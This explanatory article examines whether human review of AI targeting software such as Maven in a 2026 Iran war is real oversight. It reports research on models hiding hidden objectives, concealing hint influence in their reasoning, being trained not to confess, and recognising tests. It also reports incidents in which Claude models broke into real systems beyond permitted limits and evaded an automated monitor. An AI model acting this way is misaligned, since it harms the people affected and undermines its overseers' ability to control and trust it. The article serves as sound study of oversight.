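# Human oversight of AI targeting in the Iran war: the argument that the "human in the loop" is an illusion

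## The essay, the war and the targeting software

Human oversight of AI targeting means that a person reviews what software proposes and decides whether to use force. Military officials often point to this "human in the loop" when asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) is choosing whom an army kills. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz argued in April 2026 that this safeguard is mostly an illusion. It was the seventh week of the Iran war, in which the United States relied heavily on targeting software.

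*Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion* (Maoz, 2026), an opinion essay for *MIT Technology Review*, starts from the claim that nobody really understands the inner workings of modern AI. The people who approve a strike see the system's inputs and outputs but not what it is working towards in between, which may differ from what they meant it to do. Maoz calls this difference the "intention gap". On this account, their approval is a much weaker safeguard than the phrase "in the loop" suggests.

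Maoz studies the human will rather than weapons. He joined Chapman University in 2017 as an assistant professor of computational neuroscience, according to his staff biography, *Dr. Uri Maoz*. The biography introduces his work with a puzzle about free choice. Readers feel able to stop reading at any moment, yet it is hard to see how a brain starting from the same state could either stop or continue. In the essay, Maoz applies a related question to machines. He takes the war as his starting point but analyses no event in it, and he invented the essay's only example.

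Others linked Maoz's essay to real events. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab close to the scenario Maoz had warned about. Maoz's essay can neither confirm nor refute that claim about what went wrong in Minab.

### The war

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at American allies in the Gulf, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz. Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Iraq fought on Iran's side, while Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran in return. The United States called its air campaign Operation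 Epic Fury. The most intense bombing lasted 38 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. Maoz's essay, dated 16 April, appeared during the lull that followed.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iranian attacks on commercial ships. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by 7 December talks had stalled, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though on a much smaller scale than in the first weeks. On 4 December, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

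### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets, while people decide whether to strike. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an article by a former US Navy intelligence officer who now studies strategic technology, treats these as the two main categories of military AI.

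The first category is older than computers. Nineteenth-century naval mines exploded when any ship touched them, and air-defence systems such as the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome have long had fully automatic modes. In Ukraine, some drones now use AI to find their targets because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. The Georgia Tech article uses a looser definition than the one above, including any weapon with some ability to select or engage targets by itself, even a homing torpedo that a crew has already aimed at something. The second category gets less attention from film-makers, but according to the same article it is central to most modern militaries. It includes Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems that proposed targets in Gaza.

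A second pair of terms describes the person's role. "The loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it, striking it and checking the result, though usage varies. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on human control of AI in the US Defense Department, cites legal scholars who use "the loop" for any decision process that runs on an algorithm. A person *in* the loop must approve each use of force before it happens. A person *on* the loop watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are tired or have forty other items waiting, the strike goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it.

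An autonomous weapon may have a person on the loop or nobody at all, but decision-support software cannot fire anything, so it always has a person in the loop. The statement "there is a human in the loop" is therefore true of any decision-support system, good or bad, and a listener learns almost nothing from it about how well that person can judge what the software suggests.

The line between the two categories is also less firm than the definitions suggest. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, describes a spectrum of rising autonomy, with tools that aggregate data and detect patterns at the bottom. A system can move along that spectrum without any change to its code. If an officer approves every proposal without looking, a decision-support system works much as an autonomous weapon would, except that it waits for the officer to click.

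Maoz's essay is mostly about autonomous weapons, but the best-documented AI in the Iran war is decision support. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* makes the opposing case on this basis, arguing that targeting remains a matter of command because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and a commander takes the final decision. That is a fair description of who holds the authority, but it does not settle whether those people know enough to use it well. This part of Maoz's argument also applies to decision support, although the worry there is what the person comes to believe rather than what a weapon will do after someone activates it.

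A case from the war shows the second kind of failure with no weapon involved. In September CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the report was entirely false and came from an analyst who had used AI, and military planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake. People made every decision, but how the analyst had used the AI is not publicly known, so it is unclear whether an opaque model or a careless reader was more to blame. Keating concludes that the behaviour of the people may be the bigger risk.

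### Maven and its parts

Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the main American system, the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which a Pentagon team started to sort through drone footage from the Middle East using computer vision (software that recognises objects in images). According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Palantir then extended it to take in many other kinds of data and recommend actions based on them.

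Maven has since spread through the armed forces. A senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and attributed the rise to the war, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the defence budget. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and that few people outside the government and its contractors know how it works.

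The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained the process to an audience in March. According to Klare, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this information. An officer picks a target on the screen. Maven then identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit it and generates courses of action, each with a direction of attack and a munition. The officer selects one with a click. After the strike, Maven can use the damage reports to produce a new list of targets within minutes.

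Several kinds of software do this work, and Maoz's objection does not apply equally to all of them. It concerns black boxes, which are systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal workings they cannot follow.

According to public descriptions, the layer that combines and displays the data is a very large database with a map on top. More than 150 types of sensor feed it, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Its size makes it hard to check, but in principle an analyst can open the record for a building and see where the entry came from and how old it is. Errors in this layer are ordinary record-keeping errors. A preliminary American assessment of the Minab strike points to such an error, in intelligence maps that still treated the school as part of a military base.

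The detectors, which pick out people, vehicles and equipment in images, are convolutional neural networks, according to Sandboxx. Such a network passes an image through many layers of small numerical filters. The early layers respond to edges and textures, the later ones respond to larger shapes, and the last layer gives a score to each category, such as "truck" or "person". A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the network's numbers, often millions of them, by adjusting them until the network scores most of a large set of labelled images correctly. The detectors are black boxes in Maoz's sense because an analyst can see the picture and the label but can't read the reason for the label from the numbers in between.

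This matters more for some labels than for others. If a detector marks a truck, someone trained in imagery can check whether a truck is there without knowing anything about the filters. Sandboxx also describes the system as telling friendly forces, enemies and civilians apart, which is harder to verify by looking because the difference between a fighter and a farmer in a pickup may not be visible in the image.

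A third group of tools ranks targets and matches them with weapons. Commanders can request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. A component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then suggests a weapon for each target, based on factors such as which munition suits it. Whether these tools are black boxes depends on how their makers built them. If the ranking comes from written rules and weights, a reviewer could in principle recompute it and see why a radar station ranked above a bridge. If it comes from a model that learned from earlier choices, the reviewer is again in the position Maoz describes. It is unclear from Klare's account of Stanley's demonstration which method the tools use.

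The last part is a large language model, an AI model trained on text that can summarise documents and answer questions. When the war began, this was Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic that had been part of Maven since late 2024. Of all the parts, it is the most clearly a black box, because it produces its answers word by word from billions of learned numbers. If an officer asks it to explain an answer, the same process generates the explanation, which is not guaranteed to match how the model reached that answer. The only sure way to check a summary is to read the documents behind it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

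Published accounts differ on how much Claude did. Al-Monitor's explainer on Maven (2026) describes it as an interface that lets people without technical training question the system in plain language. The Georgia Tech article gives Claude a larger role, helping planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities, and Klare writes that commanders used Claude and Maven together to generate and rank the target lists. The difference is important to Maoz's argument. If Claude only translated questions into database searches, an officer could check the results against the database. If it shaped the order of the list, an opaque model helped determine what was bombed first, even though a person approved each target.

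The model also changed during the war. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by barring the company from its work. Anthropic received a letter from the Pentagon on 4 March, and on 20 March a Marine Corps colonel confirmed that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over. Users who had learned Claude's usual mistakes would have had to start again, because another company's model may well make different ones.

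Outsiders also face government secrecy on top of the opacity of the AI itself, a combination that the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box" in a 2025 book that DiNapoli cites. Maoz is concerned with the AI's opacity, which affects even the officers who use the system and the engineers who build it. The secrecy shuts out only the public, but it limits what anyone can say about Maven with confidence. Much of the available description comes from people with a stake in the system. Stanley gave the March walk-through at Palantir's own conference, and in September told another audience that the result was "magic on the battlefield". Neither talk, as Klare and Harper report them, included a figure for how often the detectors mislabel objects.

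## Can an operator know what an AI system is aiming at?

Maoz's case against the human in the loop has four steps.

1. AI systems interpret their instructions rather than simply carrying them out, so an order can lead to a plan that its author never had in mind.
2. Nobody can follow the computation that turns the order into a plan, and the reasons a system gives for its output are unreliable.
3. The operator therefore cannot know, before the act, what the system is aiming at.
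4. So the operator's approval is a weak safeguard.

The intention gap between system and operator can arise in two ways. Whoever set up the software may have written an objective that leaves out something they care about, or training may have produced a model that pursues something other than what its makers wrote. Someone with access can read a badly written objective, but an objective that a model picked up in training exists only in its weights, and finding it there is a research problem.

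Language models often interpret instructions correctly, but they can still act on them wrongly. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes a test of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 120 messages. The researchers recorded the model's internal state just before it replied and trained a simple classifier to read the user's intent from that state. The classifier scored well above chance on wordings it had never seen, while one that only counted words scored 0.48, about the same as a coin toss. The paper concludes that models represent what a user meant more reliably than they act on it. The test used chat messages, which are very different from strike orders, but it suggests that a bad plan does not necessarily mean the system misread the order.

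The claim about opacity has broad support. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

The inference from step 3 to step 4 is weaker. A pharmacist can catch a dangerous dose without knowing what the doctor was thinking, because the dose is written on the prescription. Similarly, an operator can reject a bad plan without knowing the aim behind it, if the fault is visible in the plan. Step 4 therefore also needs the premise that a bad aim can be undetectable from what the operator sees.

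Maoz also predicts that if one side lets its weapons act without waiting for a person, the other will feel pressed to do the same, so even weak approval may not last. Another author makes a similar argument in The Cipher Brief, claiming that an adversary that removes human approval works orders of magnitude faster than a force that keeps it. That author limits the claim to decisions where speed settles the outcome, and accepts that people add value in planning and intelligence analysis. Speed is a good reason to let a machine shoot at an incoming missile, but not to skip a check on a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. The prediction also doesn't depend on the AI being opaque, since a side with perfectly transparent AI would feel the same pressure.

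### The munitions store and the hospital

Maoz's only example is a hypothetical strike on a munitions store. An AI system plans the strike and reports a 92% chance of success. The operator approves it because the target is legitimate and the chance of success is high. The operator doesn't see that the strike will also damage a nearby children's hospital, or that this damage helps the plan work.

Apart from the 92%, the numbers in this example are fictional. Suppose the software compares two aim points on the same building. At either one, the bomb has an 80% chance of destroying the store outright. If it fails, a fire may still destroy the store unless fire crews arrive in time. After a hit on the south end, the crews drive straight to the store, and the fire destroys it in only 25% of the cases where the bomb did not. After a hit on the north end, the exploding munitions also wreck the hospital,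 so the crews go there first, and the fire destroys the store in 60% of the cases where the bomb did not.

South end: 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.85

North end: 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.60) = 0.92

| Aim point (fictional figures) | Destroyed outright | Destroyed by fire | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South end | 80% | 5% | 85% | 2 |
| North end | 80% | 12% | 92% | 60 |

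If the objective is only to maximise the chance of success, the software picks the north end, whose seven-point advantage comes entirely from the hospital. This doesn't require a hostile goal, because the objective has no term for the last column. A burning hospital is treated like the wind direction, as a fact that raises or lowers the chance of success.

Adding such a term changes the choice. Suppose the score is the chance of success minus *w* times the expected civilian deaths, where *w* is the weight on each death. The south end scores higher when 0.85 − 2*w* is greater than 0.92 − 60*w*, or when *w* is greater than 0.07 ÷ 58, about 0.0012. The software would therefore switch to the south end even if each expected death lowered the score by only as much as losing an eighth of a percentage point in the chance of success. A commander could instead set a hard limit on expected deaths and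 have the software discard every plan above it.

The example has two separate faults. The objective leaves out civilian harm, and the screen shows only the chance of success. If someone fixed only the objective, the software would propose the south end at 85%, and the operator would approve a far less harmful strike without understanding the system any better. With only the screen fixed, the operator would see 92% beside 60 expected deaths and could ask for another option. On these figures either repair would be enough, and neither involves reading the model's internal workings.

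Planners also have an ordinary safeguard outside the software. They can draw a circle around the aim point, as wide as the damage is likely to reach, and look up every building inside it. This would reveal the hospital whatever the model was computing.

The check works only if the map marks the hospital as a hospital and the circle accounts for the munitions exploding as well as the bomb, since in this example the munitions do most of the damage. The planner must also take the inputs from somewhere other than the system that proposed the strike, because a wrong entry in a shared database would make both the proposal and the check wrong.

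The example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Maoz draws. It shows that a success rate is a very poor summary of a strike, but not that the operator has to know the system's aim to stop this one. Opacity matters more when there is no full plan to check, or when the plan leaves out something important. If an autonomous weapon picks its aim point after a person has activated it, the operator has no point to draw a circle around beforehand. Decision-support software may leave the one report that cast doubt on a target out of a summary, or rank a doubtful site near the top for a reason that nobody can see. Everything on the operator's screen could still be accurate and look reasonable.

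### Asking the model for its reasons

The simplest way to learn a system's aim would be to ask it. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text recorded what produced the answer, half of step 2 would no longer hold.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included suggested answers, visual patterns and clues in the metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so a reader can't take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.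 When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old. Young repeated the design on 12 models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The best of these models disclosed much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The figures are rough, because three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

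Young found that when models followed an answer someone had suggested, they disclosed it only 53.9% of the time. A commander who asks whether a certain building is a command post is making such a suggestion. Young also counted keywords in the models' reasoning texts and final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, although final answers are also short and leave out a lot. Either way, an officer who reads only the final answer is less likely to see the hint acknowledged.

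*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by contrast, found that models which reason before answering disclose such influences significantly better than models which don't. But disclosure varies with the type of influence. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model's stated reason is therefore worth reading, but it can't rule out other influences, which is roughly all that Maoz's second step requires.

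### Looking for a hidden objective

An objective that shapes all of a model's behaviour is harder to find than a hint that affects one answer, when training has also taught the model to conceal that objective. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model. It pursued whatever the automated scorer used in its training would reward, even when the scorer was wrong. This gave it dozens of odd habits with no obvious connection, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions.

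Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. An officer using Maven is in the fourth team's position, with much less time. The exercise counts against any claim that an AI system's aims are unknowable, but the people who found this objective were specialists with access that no operator has.

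To test more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russian interests or flattery of the user. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied texts for the model being examined to continue, and it worked without access to that model's internal workings.

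Tools that read or altered the model's internal state did worse than that. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat on models trained more strongly against confession. One tool, which pushed the model's internal state towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed the false leads.

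Correct information about a model's internals did not always help the investigator, Haiku 4.5. One model cheated on programming tests, and a tool showed the investigator internal features related to the format of programming problems. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and a better investigator might have caught it. But a military reviewer who could see a model's internals would also have difficulty knowing which of many signals matters.

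*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the most readable view so far of a model's internal state, by turning it into sentences. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words. A second copy is given only the description and learns to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, on the idea that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it.

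Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's own account of the work, includes a test on the model with the chocolate recipes. An auditor who used the new tool but had no access to the training data usually failed to find the model's underlying motivation, succeeding between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other ways of reading the model's internals.

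The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention things that were not in the text the model was reading, which is easy to check. A false description of the model's reasoning would be much harder to detect, because training rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, with no direct check on whether they are true. The tool also takes a lot of computation. It writes hundreds of word fragments for every activation it reads, so nobody could run it on every step of a long task.

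Other tools of this type may also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models that learned to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it. The researchers then trained separate models to answer questions about the first models' activations, and found that this training could leave these second models unable to detect the secret word. *PRISM* (2026) proposes a method for listing all the instructions, prohibitions and subgoals that a model represents while it works, which is closer to what Maoz's operator lacks. Such a list might show a reviewer that a prohibition had dropped out, but it would not show an omission in the original order, which is the fault in the hospital example.

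### Models that went too far with the task they had

Researchers planted the hidden objective in these experiments on purpose. Evidence from models that went wrong by accident points to a different kind of gap. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did.

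Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise they were working on, and no attempts to evade oversight. It found that they recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, and that they were biased in how they read evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but these findings are unflattering. The behavior resembles the hospital example more than the hidden-objective experiments, because the models were doing what someone had asked for and gave too little weight to everyone else.

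Establishing what the models had believed was much harder. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude, based on its written reasoning, appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it regretted making such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had taken the results of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident and shown them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way in its reasoning during the incident.

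The researchers also reran the incident from a point shortly before the harmful act, after editing the transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by the same route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

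Anthropic then used the new description tool to look inside the model at the 234 points in the incident where its reasoning had described the environment as simulated. At 44 of them (19%), the tool gave a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this only weakly suggestive, and says that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company had built the model, had the complete transcript and could rerun any moment of it, but more than a month after its first report it still could not say with confidence what the model had "thought". An operator with a few minutes and a summary screen will not do better, so this is good evidence for Maoz's third step.

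### Detectors and ranking tools

All of this research concerns language models, which are only one kind of software in Maven. It applies most directly to the work Claude did, summarising documents and answering officers' questions. But the research involved quiz questions and chocolate recipes, which are very different from intelligence reports, and nobody outside the programme can say how often the models in Maven leave out what influenced their answers.

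Much less of Maoz's argument applies to the image detectors. A detector receives no orders to interpret, so the argument's first step does not apply, and it gives no reasons that could be unfaithful. It can still learn something other than what its makers wanted, though without anything resembling a plan. If most of the military trucks in its training images stood on sand, a detector may partly be responding to the sand, and an operator could not tell this from its score. Testers can measure the resulting errors by running the detector on images where they already know the answer, including trucks on grass and empty sand.

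The hospital example fits the ranking tools best, because a ranking always follows some objective. If programmers wrote the formula, anyone who reads it can notice that a term for civilian harm is missing. If the tool learned from officers' earlier choices, its objective is in effect to resemble those choices, so it will reproduce both what the officers cared about and what they overlooked when they were in a hurry. Such a tool doesn't explain its rankings in words, so the findings about misleading explanations don't apply, but a reviewer also can't ask it why one target ranks above another. The experiments on hidden objectives apply here only as a warning that a tool can behave well on most inputs and badly on a few.

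### Whether "intention" is the right word

The reply to Maoz on LessWrong objects more fundamentally that the AI used in the Minab strike was a statistical system working on old data, with no hidden objective and no intentions. It argues that speaking of the system's "intentions" confuses a convenient description with a psychological fact, as if a thermostat really wanted the room to be warm. The reply supports research into how models work as mechanisms, but says armed forces should measure what a system does under realistic conditions and treat any account of its reasons as a hypothesis. On this view, an officer needs to know how a system performs, just as one who fires a cruise missile needs to know its accuracy but not its guidance algorithm.

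The hidden-objective experiment is a useful test of this view because everyone agrees that the model had something hidden in it, which three teams had to work to find. Calling it an objective means that one short description, "does whatever the scorer rewards", accounts for dozens of habits that otherwise look unrelated. This doesn't require believing that the model has a mind. Unlike a list of measured habits, the description also predicts what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. Talk of wanting therefore adds a good deal to an explanation of this model, whereas it adds nothing for a thermostat, whose sensor and switch fully explain what it does.

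The reply holds up fairly well on method, though. The most successful tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests worked from outside, by provoking behaviour and examining the results. Anthropic's incidents are an even clearer case. When the company later tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

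A behavioural test covers only the conditions its designers thought of. One of the 56 models gave nothing but praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so a fixed set of test questions with no Anthropic employee in it would have missed the problem. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed the behaviour, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation worked, because the model kept inventing users from Anthropic, which showed the investigator where to look. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

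Anthropic's own testing failed in a similar way before the security incidents. It had never included an exercise that was impossible to solve within the rules and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which testing models from the outside was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic used its description tool on a popular set of programming problems and found signs that Claude had recognised the situation as a test on 26% of them, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its error rate in testing is a less reliable guide to its error rate in war. This concern applies mainly to language models, because an image detector that scores one picture at a time has much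 less opportunity to respond to the setting.

The reply also doubts that concepts from neuroscience, Maoz's own field, apply to such systems. A finding from July 2026 counts against the broad version of that doubt. One neuroscientific theory holds that the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude and found a set of internal patterns that it calls the J-space. Once the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can use it to give the capital, the currency or the continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but lost its more complex abilities. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who had exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers during the work, discuss the result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). A theory of the brain therefore led to experiments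 that uncovered a working part of a language model, but this does not show that the model has intentions or that an officer could read them.

Some of the most informative experiments do not require an answer to that question. In another of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When researchers reran the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. The rate was 67% when they added a record showing that the company was a long-established business, 23% when they added a notice that access was not permitted, and zero when they added a direct note from the operator. The model's behavior depended on permission and hardly at all on whether the target was real, which the researchers learned without examining the model's activations.

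The same approach would work on the munitions store if a tester thought to delete the hospital from the map and run the planning software again. In the new run, the fire crews would drive straight to the store and the estimate for the north end would drop from 92% to 85%, which would show that the plan had depended on the hospital.

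## What the Pentagon's rules require of the human

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons also rely mainly on testing, and less on the operator than Maoz supposes. His essay assumes that the guidelines depend on a human in the loop who understands the system. The main guideline, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version and does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". It permits weapons that nobody can stop after launch, and it probably doesn't apply to Maven.

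### The standard of human judgment

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate", so the level can differ from one weapon to the next.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that when his Pentagon office rewrote the directive, it deliberately left out the term "human in the loop" because people use it in too many ways. In his account, human judgment means that a person makes an informed decision before anyone uses force, and is accountable for that decision. The decision can come well before the weapon picks a target.

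Horowitz's first example is the Phalanx, a gun that has protected navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can set it to engage missiles automatically when more arrive than a person can track. Humans exercise judgment when the commander authorises the gun's use and when the sailor switches it to automatic. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile that finds its target with computer vision in a place where communications are down. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but he thinks it meets the standard because a commander authorised the force and an operator fired the missile. He expects an autonomous tank to need much closer supervision because it would encounter a far wider variety of situations and targets.

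Senior officials sometimes refer to a human-in-the-loop requirement, but Horowitz says no such policy exists except for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using these weapons.

The directive's text doesn't support Annett and Giordano's claim that it "mandates human involvement" in all operational use of AI-based systems, and they cite no paragraph for it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator", and it sets out how to get such a weapon approved. Weapons with an operator who can step in are only one type of autonomous weapon under this definition. The directive also doesn't cover some uses of AI, including cyber operations.

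Annett and Giordano are right in a weaker sense. The directive places duties on the people who authorise, direct and operate a weapon, so somebody must always have decided to use it. Horowitz would agree with that much. But such a rule still allows the weapon to fire with nobody watching.

### Testing, review and what operators must understand

Most of the directive deals with the period before a weapon reaches the field. Developers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour, and test again when the software changes. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

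These rules address something close to Maoz's intention gap. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. The damage to the children's hospital in Maoz's example would very likely count. The directive's remedy is to test the weapon and limit where and for how long it can act. It doesn't require anyone to read the weapon's aims, so on this point it is closer to the LessWrong reply than to Maoz.

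Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects other than the target. Supervised defensive systems such as the Phalanx are exempt. So are purely semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

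The directive does require some understanding of the weapon. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must be able to see the state of the system and know how to switch its functions on and off. Training must teach operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can do and what its limits are. The technology and its data sources must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the harm a mistake could cause.

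A pilot could meet the requirements on controls and training for an autopilot without having seen its code. The rule on transparency is closer to what Maoz has in mind. Read strictly, it would prohibit fielding a weapon with an image detector whose labels no one can explain. But the "relevant personnel" may be engineers rather than the officer who approves a strike, and "explainable" may only mean that someone can describe how the makers trained the detector and how often it errs. Only the looser reading would allow neural networks in weapons at all.

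The 2023 version of the directive applied during the heaviest bombing of Iran, in March and early April, but the Pentagon may have changed it since. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed it. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version is in force.

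One aim of the memorandum is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego fears that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or leave operators less room for judgment. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. Because the directive is departmental policy, the board could apparently waive parts of it even without a rewrite. It could not waive the testing rules that a bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write into law.

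### Why the directive probably does not cover Maven

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". On the ordinary reading, decision-support software such as Maven is not a weapon system, so none of the rules above apply to it.

Maven could arguably count as part of a weapon system under the directive, which leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. That definition includes the related equipment a weapon needs in order to work. A missile is of little use unless its crew knows where to send it, and in this war that information often came from Maven. CSIS argues that the software running the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right. But it says this would require a new definition and new regulation, which suggests that such software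 doesn't count now.

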